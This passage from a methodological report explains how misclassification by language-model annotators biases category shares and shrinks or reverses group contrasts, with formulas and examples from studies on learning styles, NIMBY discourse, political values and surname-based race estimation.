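| Intuitive (truly 25.5%) | GPT-4o | 11 of 39 | 19.0% | 0 of 39 | 1.3% |
| | Gemini | 5 of 39 | 7.8% | 4 of 39 | 6.5% |
| Global (truly 35.9%) | GPT-4o | 13 of 55 | 13.7% | 4 of 55 | 12.4% |
| | Gemini | 6 of 55 | 7.8% | 12 of 55 | 18.3% |
| Reflective (truly 47.7%) | GPT-4o | 65 of 73 | 79.7% | 30 of 73 | 35.9% |
| | Gemini | 3 of 73 | 3.3% | 9 of 73 | 10.5% |

The accuracy scores don't show most of this. On the first dimension, a program that always printed "Sensing" would be right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and Gemini 73%, both without examples. On the second, always printing "Sequential" would score 64.1%, while GPT-4o scored 67% and Gemini 64%. Gemini classified 98 of the 153 students correctly on that dimension, as many as the program would. On the third, always printing the most common label would score 52.3%, while GPT-4o scored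 58% and Gemini 53%.

In zero-shot classification, GPT-4o found only 28% of the Intuitive learners, but its total was much closer to the true number because it also called 18 of the 114 Sensing learners Intuitive. Its break-even prevalence is 18%, so in a class where only 10% of the students were Intuitive, the same error rates would make it overcount them, reporting 17%. It is also doubtful whether GPT-4o could tell the two groups apart at all. It used the Intuitive label for 28% of Intuitive learners and 16% of Sensing learners, and with so few students, chance could produce that difference.

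### Why the favourite label matched the majority

On the first two dimensions, both models favoured the label that most students had. They could not have learned the balance of the data, because a zero-shot model processes one dialogue at a time, its weights do not change between dialogues, and the prompt contains no labelled students. A conventional classifier trained on labelled students would learn that most of them are Sensing (114 of the 153), which would explain the same pattern in its results.

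The two matches may instead be luck. With two labels, the one a model favours has an even chance of being the majority class, so two matches are not very surprising. Zamanifard and colleagues suggest that training text is full of tutorials and worked examples, which make concrete, stepwise reasoning look typical. That text probably also includes earlier research on learning styles, which found similar majorities among technical students. A model could then have learned a pattern about students in general that also holds in this sample. Or the task itself may be responsible, since almost anyone working through a problem with a chatbot, turn by turn, may seem like a step-by-step thinker.

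The researchers also refined their prompts on 12 pilot dialogues by comparing the models' answers with the questionnaire labels, so a little information about the labels could have leaked into the prompts. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The third dimension does show that the choice of model matters. The sample was nearly balanced, with 80 Active and 73 Reflective learners, but GPT-4o labeled 80% of the students Reflective, while Gemini labeled 97% of them Active. Both models classified the same dialogues, so neither the sample's balance nor the dialogues' content can explain the opposite skews by itself.

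Labelled examples give a model information about the class balance, but here they made GPT-4o worse at finding Intuitive learners. It used the Intuitive label only twice, both times wrongly for a Sensing learner, yet its accuracy on that dimension rose from 70% to 73%. On the third dimension, it switched to favouring Active. Zamanifard and colleagues drew the 60 examples at random and checked that each style appeared as evenly as the class distribution allowed, but they don't report the resulting mix, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o was favouring the majority label in the examples, as GPT-3 did in the earlier tests of majority-label bias.

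Newer models can change just as abruptly. In Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 45.5% of the questions in a balanced legal test without examples, and to 98.7% with them. (The study comes from Aethis, a company with a competing rule-based system.)

### Weak evidence and the likeliest label

A model that always picks the most likely label may never predict a rare class, even if all its probabilities are correct. Suppose 50 of 200 students are Intuitive and the rest are Sensing. The only clue is talk of abstract ideas, which appears in 60% of the Intuitive students' dialogues and 30% of the Sensing students'. The clue then appears for 30 Intuitive and 45 Sensing students, so a student who shows it has a 40% chance of being Intuitive. Of the 125 students without the clue, 20 are Intuitive, or 16%. Both chances are below 50%, so the model labels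 every student Sensing.

Neither probability (40% or 16%) reaches 50%, so a model that always picks the likelier label will call all 200 students Sensing, and its tpr for Intuitive learners will be zero. Its accuracy will be 75%, the highest possible with that clue. The model misses the Intuitive learners only because it turns the probabilities into hard labels. Averaging the probabilities instead gives (75 × 0.40 + 125 × 0.16)/200 = 0.25, the correct share of Intuitive learners.

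That calculation started from the true prevalence of 25%, which a zero-shot model doesn't have. If the model implicitly treats the two styles as equally common, the clue raises the chance of "Intuitive" to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. It then labels all 75 students with the clue as Intuitive and reports a prevalence of 37.5%. Only the assumed prevalence has changed. The model can miss the rare class entirely if that assumption is too low, and can overcount it if the assumption is too high.

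Such assumptions seem to vary widely between models. In a November 2026 test reported in *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to score 10,000 payment transactions. The positive class, which Visa, their employer, does not disclose, made up 10% of the transactions. The three best models had average scores between 0.06 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Astra gave positive transactions an average of 0.26 and negative ones 0.09, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro gave positive transactions 0.92 and negative ones 0.83.

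These scores lead to opposite errors if a user labels everything above 0.5 as positive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median score was 0.965, so it would label at least half the transactions positive when only a tenth are. Perplexity-Decider-v1.2, an open model built for making decisions, put 99.9% of its scores between 0.59 and 0.69, so it would label nearly all of them positive. GPT-6 Astra would probably miss many positives, since it gave them an average score well below 0.5, though Dou and colleagues don't report hard labels.

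The researchers credit the top models with better calibration to the base rate. This reading is generous, because they set the 10% rate themselves by sampling from data in which positives are extremely rare. Unless the prompt disclosed that rate, the models had no way to calibrate to it. GPT-6 Astra gives negatives an average score of about 0.09, so its average on transactions in their natural proportions would still be about 0.09, which would be far too high.

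### Categories for whatever is left over

Language models do poorly on labels such as "Unknown" and "Other" even when those labels are common. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026), six language models sorted 2,000 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database into nine attack types. On "Unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.03, Gemini 3 Flash 0.07 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.09, while three smaller open models scored between 0.12 and 0.17. Among three classifiers trained on labelled incidents, ConfliBERT scored 0.65, Confli-mBERT 0.61 and ConflLlama 0.49.

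Rarity can't be the reason, because "Unknown" is the third most common label in the database's test set, at 10.6%. Gemini 3 Flash beat every trained classifier on hijackings (0.77 against 0.67 for the best of them) and on sieges with hostages (0.38 against 0.35). The sample contained only 8 hijackings and 12 sieges. A model can recognise a hijacking from the ordinary meaning of the word, but "Unknown" depends on which reports the database's human coders judged too vague. Even ConfliBERT put 1,717 of the 4,328 "Unknown" incidents in the full test set under armed assault.

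F1 doesn't show whether the models used "Unknown" too rarely or for the wrong incidents. Labelling every incident "Unknown" would have given an F1 of about 0.2, higher than any of the six models scored, so they are unlikely to have used the label for nearly everything. Meher describes the test as zero-shot, but the published prompt contains five labelled examples, none of them "Unknown", which may have steered the models away from the label. The prompt included an instruction to use "Unknown" for vague descriptions, but this evidently wasn't enough to make the models use it accurately.

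*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) lists unstated annotation conventions as one reason Jev, a model built to make decisions, does worse than trained classifiers on some datasets. Tai and Li found direct signs of this problem in the written instructions for human coders. "Other" had the lowest F1 of twelve event types with Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.40. When they clarified vague or contradictory rules, the errors they had traced to those rules became less frequent on new documents.

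Models can also overcount leftover categories, as they did with "Other" and "neutral" in the Bengali benchmark. In Tai and Li's second dataset, which consists of statements about European summits, the leftover category was "Descriptive". Its precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.82, so the model reported about 1.4 times as many descriptive statements as the test sample contained.

The overcount may not hold outside the sample, though. Tai and Li sampled by category, and if a quarter of the sample was descriptive, those figures imply a false positive rate of 0.19 and a break-even prevalence of 51%. In the full collection, 60.5% of the statements are descriptive, so the same error rates would give a reported share of 57%, a slight undercount.

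### When another classifier learns from the labels

Researchers sometimes have a language model label a few thousand texts and then train a smaller, cheaper classifier on them. The second classifier learns the class balance of the language model's labels, including its errors.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa on labels from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The Qwen prompts contained three labelled examples, so this was few-shot prompting. On evenly split film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.8% with human labels and at least 93.0% with Qwen's. Accuracy fell much more on unbalanced data, and macro-F1 fell further than accuracy. For toxic tweets, labels from the larger Qwen model lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 83.9% and macro-F1 from 75.2 to 56.5. For political manifestos, labels from the smaller model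 lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 66.0% and macro-F1 from 79.4 to 41.9.

Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both Qwen and the RoBERTa classifiers did consistently worse on minority classes. They don't give recall or reported shares for each class, so it's unclear whether the classifiers undercounted or overcounted those classes.

More labels of the same kind are unlikely to help. Lu and Smith split the expected error into two parts:

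error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P is the true label probabilities, P_S is the probabilities behind the language model's labels, and P̂ is what the second classifier learns. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is an average over possible training sets. More training data can shrink the second part, but the first stays the same however many texts the language model labels. In the experiments, the classifiers did stop improving earlier when they learned from Qwen's labels. Using a larger language model didn't reliably fix this either, since the 7-billion-parameter model's labels gave worse results on the tweets than the smaller model's. Human labels for the texts on which Qwen changed its answer between prompts brought macro-F1 on the tweets back to 74.1.

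### Rare categories that come out too large

The clearest overcounting appears in Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Not in My Backyard*, a study of how people in ten American cities talk about homelessness. Three trained annotators labelled 1,698 posts, news passages and council remarks, and the majority vote became the reference label. Opposition to having shelters or services nearby, known as NIMBY for "not in my backyard", appeared in 2.5% of the texts. Factual claims appeared in 83.4%. Six models then labelled the same texts without examples. Adding the published gaps to the true shares gives:

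| Model | NIMBY (truly 2.5%) | Factual claim (truly 83.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 4.2% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.2% | 28.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 19.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0% | 54.7% |

Every model overcounted the rare category and undercounted the common one, as expected from the formula. Even a low false positive rate inflates the count of a category this rare. GPT-4.1 reported nearly three times the actual amount of NIMBY opposition, and a false positive rate of 4% to 7% is enough to produce that.

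The pattern does not always hold. Karr and colleagues also give gaps averaged over all six models, with and without examples in the prompt. In these averages, the models overcounted nine of the twelve categories with a true share below 20%. They undercounted genuine questions, rhetorical questions and discussion of money by about one or two percentage points. Questions are easy to recognise from their form, which may keep false alarms low.

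The models may overcount "not in my backyard" (NIMBY) attitudes without preferring that label. They seem to have treated a text's subject as evidence of the attitude, much as GPT-J did with the vocabulary of hateful tweets. Karr and colleagues looked at 117 texts that at least three of the six models had wrongly tagged as NIMBY. Of these, 90% contained words about housing or homelessness, compared with 72% of the texts that no model had wrongly tagged, and 32% contained a question mark, compared with 10%. Only 8.5% contained a verb of opposition. Five models wrongly tagged a post complaining that people want affordable housing but won't give up their own garages and backyards.

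Whether the models overcount or undercount the minority class can depend on how many models or annotators must agree on a label. If one model's tag is enough, the six together overcount NIMBY by 21 percentage points. If half of them must agree, the overcount is 5.7 points, and if all six must, almost no texts are labeled NIMBY. The reference labels are just as sensitive to the agreement rule. All three annotators agreed on only 4 of the 42 NIMBY texts, and another 135 texts got a single annotator's vote. Counting those as well would raise the reference share to 10.4%, and GPT-4.1's 6.8% would become an undercount.

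Classifiers can also overcount common categories. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports that the base version of LLaDA, one of the diffusion models from the label-collapse study, overused the very common Reuters topic "earn" (company earnings) and underused several rare commodity topics. But it also overused "livestock" and "money-supply". The version trained to follow instructions had about half the average error in topic shares, though it still used "trade" much too often.

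The newest frontier models also err in different directions. In a small test in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), models read records of AI agents at work and looked for the step where a mistake happened. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged none of the 10 successful runs, but found no mistake in more than a third of the 30 failed ones. The GPT-6 models erred in the opposite direction. If Opus's false positive rate were zero, it would undercount failures however common they were, but 10 successful runs are too few to establish that the rate is zero.

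### When to expect which

For a rare category, false alarms have to be extremely uncommon before the total comes out too low. The condition is

fpr < (1 − tpr) × π / (1 − π)

If 2% of texts belong to a category and a classifier's true positive rate is 0.8, it will overcount that category unless its false positive rate is below about 0.4%. Few of the classifiers described here come close to that. A model that answers a separate yes/no question about each rare category will therefore probably overcount, especially if harmless texts share the category's vocabulary.

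The model is likely to undercount a rare class when it must pick a single label and the text gives only weak evidence for the rare one, as with the learning styles. It then picks the rare label only if that label scores higher than the common one, which may almost never happen. A strict cut-off has the same effect, because it removes real cases along with false alarms. Otherwise, rare categories are more at risk of being overcounted and common ones of being undercounted, because a common category has many cases to miss and few outsiders to add by mistake.

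There is no good default guess about whether the classifier will miss or overcount leftover categories, because the outcome depends on conventions that the prompt may not state. In every case, a test on labelled data helps only if it uses the same model, prompt and cut-off as the real analysis, and if its estimates of tpr and fpr are entered into the formula with the prevalence of the real collection.

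## Why do wrong labels shrink the difference between two groups?

Many researchers want to measure a group contrast, the difference in a category's share between two groups. For example, they might ask whether party manifestos appeal to a certain value more often than news articles do. They already know which documents are manifestos and which are news articles, so the model labels only the outcome, whether each sentence appeals to the value. Errors in those labels usually make the contrast look smaller than it is.

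### From 8 points to 3.6

In an example from *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. The classifier finds half of the sentences that express the value (a tpr of 0.50) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (an fpr of 0.05).

| | True share | Correct detections | False alarms | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
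| Manifestos | 14% | 7.0% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| News | 6% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Contrast | 8 points | 4.0 points | −0.4 points | 3.6 points |

The two reported shares average 9.5%, close to the true 10%, so the average barely shows that the difference between the groups has shrunk by more than half.

The formula for the reported share explains the loss. It can be rearranged as

reported share = fpr + (tpr − fpr) × π

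If the classifier has the same tpr and fpr in groups A and B, subtracting one share from the other removes the lone fpr and gives the rule that Collot and colleagues state:

reported contrast = (tpr − fpr) × (π_A − π_B)

Here the expected measured difference is 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 points, though individual samples will vary around this average. The factor 0.45 is tpr − fpr, the attenuation slope, which equals 1 only if the classifier makes no errors.

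Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, showed the same flattening in the counts of a single classifier, which had an F1 of nearly 0.90 and was trained on equal numbers of positive and negative texts. It overcounted positives when they were rare and undercounted them when they were common, so anyone who used it to track a topic from month to month would see smaller rises and falls than actually occurred. Forman also points out that if tpr equals fpr, the classifier is worthless and every contrast shrinks to zero, and that if tpr is below fpr, the contrast changes sign.

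### Why noise in a number is different

Suppose the outcome is an essay score that averages 60 in one group and 55 in the other. A grader adds or subtracts up to 10 points at random. These errors average out to zero in both groups, so the expected averages are still 60 and 55. The scores vary more, so the difference is harder to detect, but it is no smaller. *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary noise in a numerical outcome leaves the estimated treatment effect in a clinical trial unbiased but makes the trial more likely to miss a real effect.

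Errors in a yes-or-no label can't average out like this. When the truth is "yes", the only possible error is "no", and when the truth is "no", the only possible error is "yes". If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the average error in a group is

average error = fpr × (1 − π) − (1 − tpr) × π

Wrong labels change the manifestos' share by 4.3 − 7.0 = −2.7 points and the news share by 4.7 − 3.0 = +1.7 points. Because the higher share falls and the lower share rises, the difference between them shrinks by 4.4 of its 8 points. This happens even if the labels are flipped at random, because the group with more true "yes" answers has more of them to lose.

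Bounded numerical scales have a milder form of the problem, since an error in grading a perfect essay can only lower its score. Random noise also shrinks an estimate when it affects the predictor and not the outcome. In a simulation in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026), such noise lowered a regression slope from 0.49 to 0.29.

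### Wrong totals and flat contrasts

Label bias and weak discrimination do different kinds of damage. Label bias mainly moves the reported shares up or down together, while weak discrimination (a poor ability to tell the two classes apart) brings them closer to each other. The table adds two invented classifiers to the one in the example:

| Classifier | tpr | fpr | Manifestos (truly 14%) | News (truly 6%) | Average (truly 10%) | Contrast (truly 8 points) |
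|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.50 | 0.05 | 11.3% | 7.7% | 9.5% | 3.6 points |
| Strong lean towards "yes" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% | 3.6 points |
| Little discrimination | 0.19 | 0.09 | 10.4% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 0.8 points |

The classifier with a strong label bias produces a total more than five times the true one, but it shrinks the difference between groups no more than in the example. The classifier that barely distinguishes the classes produces the correct total but shrinks the difference by nine tenths. A correct total is therefore not evidence that a comparison between groups is correct.

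Label bias can still flatten contrasts if it is extreme. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything has a tpr and an fpr that are both close to 1, which leaves almost no gap between them. Balanced accuracy captures the effect on contrasts, because

tpr − fpr = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

With a balanced accuracy of 0.70, which may sound respectable, only 40% of a contrast survives.

For some real classifiers the factor is far lower. In the learning-style study, GPT-4o's zero-shot "Intuitive" label had a tpr of 0.28 and an fpr of 0.16, which would shrink the true difference between groups to about an eighth of its size. Zamanifard and colleagues did not use these labels to compare groups of students, so the following example is only a calculation from their counts. If the true share of Intuitive learners were 20 points higher in one group than in another, and the error rates were the same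 in both, GPT-4o's labels would show a gap of about 2.5 points. Detecting that gap would take roughly fifty times as many students as detecting the true one. Because the study included so few Intuitive learners, the 2.5-point figure has a rough 95% interval of −0.6 to 5.6 points.

### A test on manifestos and news

Yeste and Rosso measured how much real differences between groups shrink. Their reference labels come from experts who coded news articles and party manifestos for the 19 values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement and security. The documents were written in nine languages, and the classifiers were given English machine translations. The test set has 14,569 sentences, about a tenth of them from manifestos.

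The main system is a supervised classifier, not a large language model that answers a prompt. It averages the probabilities from three classifiers that Yeste and Rosso trained on labelled sentences, all based on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. Its results therefore show how classification errors affect contrasts between groups, but not how well zero-shot classification works.

For each value, Yeste and Rosso compared manifestos with news (19 contrasts in total) and every source language with every other (684). They plotted the estimated contrasts against the experts' and fitted a line through the origin, whose slope is called the attenuation slope. If the slope is 0.6, a 10-point difference in the experts' labels appears as 6 points in the estimates.

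The classifier's probabilities were turned into estimates in several ways. One method counted a value as present when its probability was above 0.5. Another used the single threshold that gave the best macro-F1 on a separate set of annotated sentences. A third, prevalence-matched thresholds, gave each value its own threshold, set so that the classifier applied the label to those annotated sentences as often as the experts did. A fourth, calibrated averages, calibrated the probabilities and then averaged them without assigning hard labels.

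| Estimate | Reported total ÷ true total | Slope, manifestos against news | Slope, between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Best macro-F1 threshold | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Prevalence-matched thresholds | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Calibrated averages | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

Calibrated averages get the total right but lose a third of the differences between manifestos and news and almost two thirds of those between languages. The 14% and 6% example helps to explain why. Suppose there are equally many sentences from each group, and the classifier's only output is whether it flags a sentence. Of the flagged sentences, 52.6% express the value, as do 5.5% of the others, so these are the calibrated probabilities. Averaging them gives 10.85% for manifestos and 9.15% for news. The overall average is correct, at exactly 10%, but the difference is only 1.7 points,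 less than half the difference in the counts. It shrinks because flagged sentences from both groups get the same probability, although those from manifestos are more likely to be true cases.

Yeste and Rosso found that the slope for prevalence-matched thresholds is close to 1, at 0.96, because two errors cancel out. The formula assumes that error rates are the same in both groups, but the classifier's differed. For the value "Universalism: concern", it wrongly flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences that lacked the value, compared with 2.8% of such news sentences. It also found more of the true cases in manifestos (55%) than in news (41%). Across the 19 values, those expressed more often in manifestos than in news also tended to have more false alarms in manifestos. These extra false alarms widen the contrast about as much as the other errors narrow it. In the 14% and 6% example, raising the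 fpr to 10% for manifestos alone would bring the reported contrast back up from 3.6 to 7.9 points. The errors may not balance this well in another collection.

Even the language contrasts probably shrank less than equal error rates would imply. When a classifier applies a label as often as the experts do, its recall equals its F1, and the macro-F1 here was 0.34. An average tpr of about a third would leave roughly a third of each contrast, but 58% survived. (This is only a rough comparison, because the slope gives more weight to values with large contrasts.)

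Differences in annotation might also explain some of the shrinkage between languages. A separate team annotated each language, and the teams' habits varied widely. They marked at least one value in 86% of the Hebrew sentences, but in only 30% of the French and English ones. A classifier that applies one standard to all the translations will not reproduce these habits, and arguably should not. To remove the differences in overall rate, Yeste and Rosso repeated the comparison using each value's share of all the values found in a language, and reached the same conclusions.

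Shrinkage also hides real differences. Of the 684 language contrasts, 126 were statistically significant in the experts' labels, and the counts with prevalence-matched thresholds detected 49% of these. None of the supervised classifiers produced a significant contrast in the wrong direction. (Yeste and Rosso also tested corrections that use annotated documents from each group, and the best of them detected 86%.)

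### The language model's labels

Yeste and Rosso also tested labels from two versions of Gemma-2-9B, an open model that Google released in 2024. Neither version is zero-shot, because they prompted one with labelled examples and fine-tuned the other (trained it further) on the labelled sentences.

With examples in the prompt, Gemma assigned 86% too many values in total, or 61% too many when a separate step first decided whether a sentence expressed any value. The fine-tuned version assigned 54% too few. Only 53% to 63% of Gemma's contrasts between manifestos and news were within sampling error of the experts' contrasts. The supervised classifier with prevalence-matched thresholds was within sampling error on all 19.

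The difference between manifestos and news reversed for one value, stimulation, which covers excitement and novelty. Experts found it in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, so it was 4.8 points more common in manifestos. The prompted Gemma with the separate first step assigned it to 1.7% of manifesto sentences and 4.9% of news sentences, making it 3.2 points more common in news.

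These figures show that Gemma's error rates differed between the two groups. Even if every Stimulation label in the manifestos had been wrong, the false positive rate there would have been at most 1.8%. In the news, the share of sentences Gemma labelled Stimulation was 2.8 percentage points higher than the experts' share, so its false positive rate there was at least 2.9%. The reversal also appeared without the extra step and on a second set of sentences, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of the test set. But all the prompted results come from one run with one selection of examples, and a different selection might not have reversed the contrast.

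Gemma-2-9B is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Yeste and Rosso did not count values with larger models, so their results don't show how well a current frontier model would do.

### When the error rates differ between groups

If each group has its own error rates, two more terms join the formula:

reported contrast = (tpr_B − fpr_B) × (π_A − π_B) + (tpr_A − tpr_B) × π_A + (fpr_A − fpr_B) × (1 − π_A)

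For a rare category, the last term can cause the most error, because 1 − π_A is close to 1 and the contrast includes almost the whole difference in false positive rates. In the example, raising the false positive rate in the news from 5% to 9% is enough to make the category appear slightly more common in news than in manifestos.

High overall accuracy does little to protect against this. In a simulation published in February 2026, *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang generated records for 10,000 patients, half of whom received a new antibiotic. They set the drug to raise the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. Three simulated annotators then labelled which patients had the side effect, and Yang and Wang estimated the drug's effect from each set of labels. The last column, calculated from the simulation's settings, shows what happens to the percentage-point gap between treated and untreated patients.

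| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truly 1.0) | Reported gap (truly about 20 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | about 14 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in untreated | 93.6% | 0.37 | about 8 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in untreated | 93.8% | 1.43 | about 27 |

The annotator with random errors is the least accurate, but its estimate is closest to the truth. The other two have almost the same accuracy, yet one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose these error rates themselves, so the simulation shows that such distortions are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

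Error rates can differ between two groups even when the same model and prompt are used for both. A false positive rate is an average over easy and difficult negatives, and the groups may contain different proportions of each. If models mistake mentions of housing for opposition to local shelters, as they often did in the study by Karr and colleagues, a city where people talk more about housing will get more false positives, even if opposition there is no more common than elsewhere. Models may also respond to features unrelated to the category. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that cues of prestige shifted models' annotations, and warns that such errors can weaken, exaggerate or reverse a relationship.

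The largest test on real data suggests that unequal error rates are common. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, to label texts for 37 social science tasks. About nine in ten of their prompts were zero-shot. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was more common in one known group than in another, comparing, for example, texts by men with texts by women.

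Missed differences were the most frequent error, as expected from shrinkage. GPT-4o's labels missed 32% of the differences that were significant with the reference labels, and the smallest Llama model's labels missed 59%. But GPT-4o's labels also produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the reference labels showed none. Equal error rates cannot easily explain so many false findings, because they multiply the true difference by a factor, which leaves a difference of zero at zero. Randomly assigned labels, which have an attenuation slope of zero, produced false findings only 8% of the time. Unequal error rates may not explain all of GPT-4o's false findings, since some were borderline cases in which changing a few labels could change the result. Depending on the model, between 4% and 16% of true differences were significant in the wrong direction.

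Even when the labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, its size was off by 41% on average for GPT-4o and 77% for the smallest Llama model. These averages don't show how much of the error is shrinkage, because they count overestimates and underestimates alike and leave out differences that shrank too much to be significant.

Yang and Wang also reran two published studies with labels from eight language models. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in American primary schools. Human graders' scores for the pupils' social studies essays gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. An essay score is a number, so random noise would not shrink the difference in points. If the effects are in standard deviations, as is usual in education, noise would shrink them by widening the spread of the scores. But then the models that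 agreed best with the human graders should have given the largest effects. Instead, gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73) and gave a fairly small effect, while Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.65 and gave the largest effect. Some of the models probably graded the two groups differently.

The other study tested whether Russian state television links the country's officials to good economic news more than to bad. With labels from human crowd workers, a mention of officials was 24 percentage points more likely in good news than in bad. Labels from two of the eight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, reversed the result. Whether a news item credits or blames officials is partly open to interpretation, so the reversal may reflect a different reading of the question as well as mistakes. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used only one of these two models would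 reach the opposite conclusion.

Error rates don't always differ much between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with the judgements of individual annotators from different demographic groups. Across three datasets, none of 21 tests found a significant difference in error rates between groups after correction for multiple testing. The largest gap was on the CSC dataset, where the model disagreed with 38% of Black annotators' labels and with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. These results don't rule out a distorted comparison between groups, because the tests combined misses and false alarms into one error rate. Two groups can have the same overall rate even if the model misses more cases in one and raises more false alarms in the other.

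### When shrinkage is guaranteed

Wrong labels must, on average, shrink the difference between two groups' shares if the outcome is yes or no, the researcher knows who belongs to which group, the true positive rate (tpr) and the false positive rate (fpr) are each the same in both groups, and the tpr is higher than the fpr. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* adds that the errors must be independent of any other errors in the data. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, when there are mistakes in both the grouping and the outcome, effects often shrink but not always, even if the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. If the tpr or the fpr differs between the groups, the measured difference can shrink, grow, reverse or be correct by chance.

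The guarantee applies to the difference between the two groups' shares, but not to their ratio. Martin points out in *Example of Misclassification Bias* that a measure which misses 30% of cases but has no false positives leaves a risk ratio of 2.0 unchanged, because it lowers both groups' shares by the same proportion. If the classifier in the manifesto example had an fpr of zero, it would report 7% and 3%. The difference would fall from 8 points to 4, but the share for manifestos would still be 2.3 times the share for news. With the original fpr of 0.05, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

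Equal error rates are also easy to confuse with a condition that has the opposite effect, in which a label means the same thing in both groups. *Determination of Offset Values in Binary Regression Models* (Heo, 2026) assumes this condition. If, for instance, 80% of the people labelled "yes" and 10% of those labelled "no" are truly "yes" in each group, the true difference is 0.7 times the reported one, so the labels exaggerate it by about 43%. In Heo's scenarios about patients taking medication as prescribed, the uncorrected differences were 25% to 317% too large. When the true shares differ between groups, both conditions can hold only if the labels are perfect or useless. Checking whether either holds requires reference labels from both groups.

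## What happens when the model's label decides who is in which group?

Sometimes researchers know the outcome but not who is in which group. A voter file may list everyone's party but not their race, and a job advertisement may state the salary without a field for remote work. If a model sorts the people or jobs into groups, its errors put some in the wrong group, which changes both groups' average outcomes.

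### How the groups mix

Suppose 200 of 1,000 voters belong to group A and 800 to group B, and 70% of A and 30% of B support a policy. A model labels 80% of the A voters and 10% of the B voters as A.

| | Truly A | Truly B | Total | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 160 | 80 | 240 | 56.7% |
| Labelled B | 40 | 720 | 760 | 32.1% |

A third of the voters labelled A really belong to B, and they lower the average for the group labelled A. The 40 A voters labelled B slightly raise the average for that group. The gap between the averages falls from 40 points to 24.6.

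If the errors have nothing to do with the outcome, the loss follows a formula that the economist Dennis Aigner derived in 1973:

reported gap = (1 − FDR − FOR) × true gap

FDR, the false discovery rate, is the share of voters labelled A who don't belong in A (80/240, or 0.333). FOR, the false omission rate, is the share of voters labelled B who belong in A (40/760, or 0.053). The factor is therefore 0.614.

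When a model labels the outcome, the corresponding factor is tpr − fpr, which would be 0.7 here regardless of group size. The factor depends heavily on group size when the model labels the groups instead. If only 20 of the 1,000 voters belonged to A, the same error rates would put 16 A voters and 98 B voters in the group labelled A, leaving only 14% of the gap.

Errors that are related to the outcome can also widen a gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is home to 70 of 100 people in the advantaged group and 30 of 100 in the disadvantaged group, so the true gap in approvals is 40 percentage points. An analyst who guesses group from neighbourhood labels everyone with a loan as advantaged and everyone without one as disadvantaged, and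 so reports a gap of 100 points. If the same number of errors had occurred at random, the reported gap would have been 16 points.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

American researchers who lack data on race often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group with figures on where each group lives:

p(race | surname, place) ∝ p(place | race) × p(surname | race) × p(race)

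The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Researchers can turn the resulting probabilities into a hard label by choosing the most likely race, or use them as weights, so that someone with a 61% chance of being Black counts in the Black group with a weight of 0.61.

Weighting can shrink a gap even more. Suppose two surnames are equally common in a town. Of the people with the first surname, 90% are Black and 10% are White. Of those with the second, 20% are Black and 80% are White. Whatever their surname, 70% of Black residents and 20% of White residents are registered Democrats, a gap of 50 points. So 65% of people with the first surname are Democrats, and 30% of those with the second.

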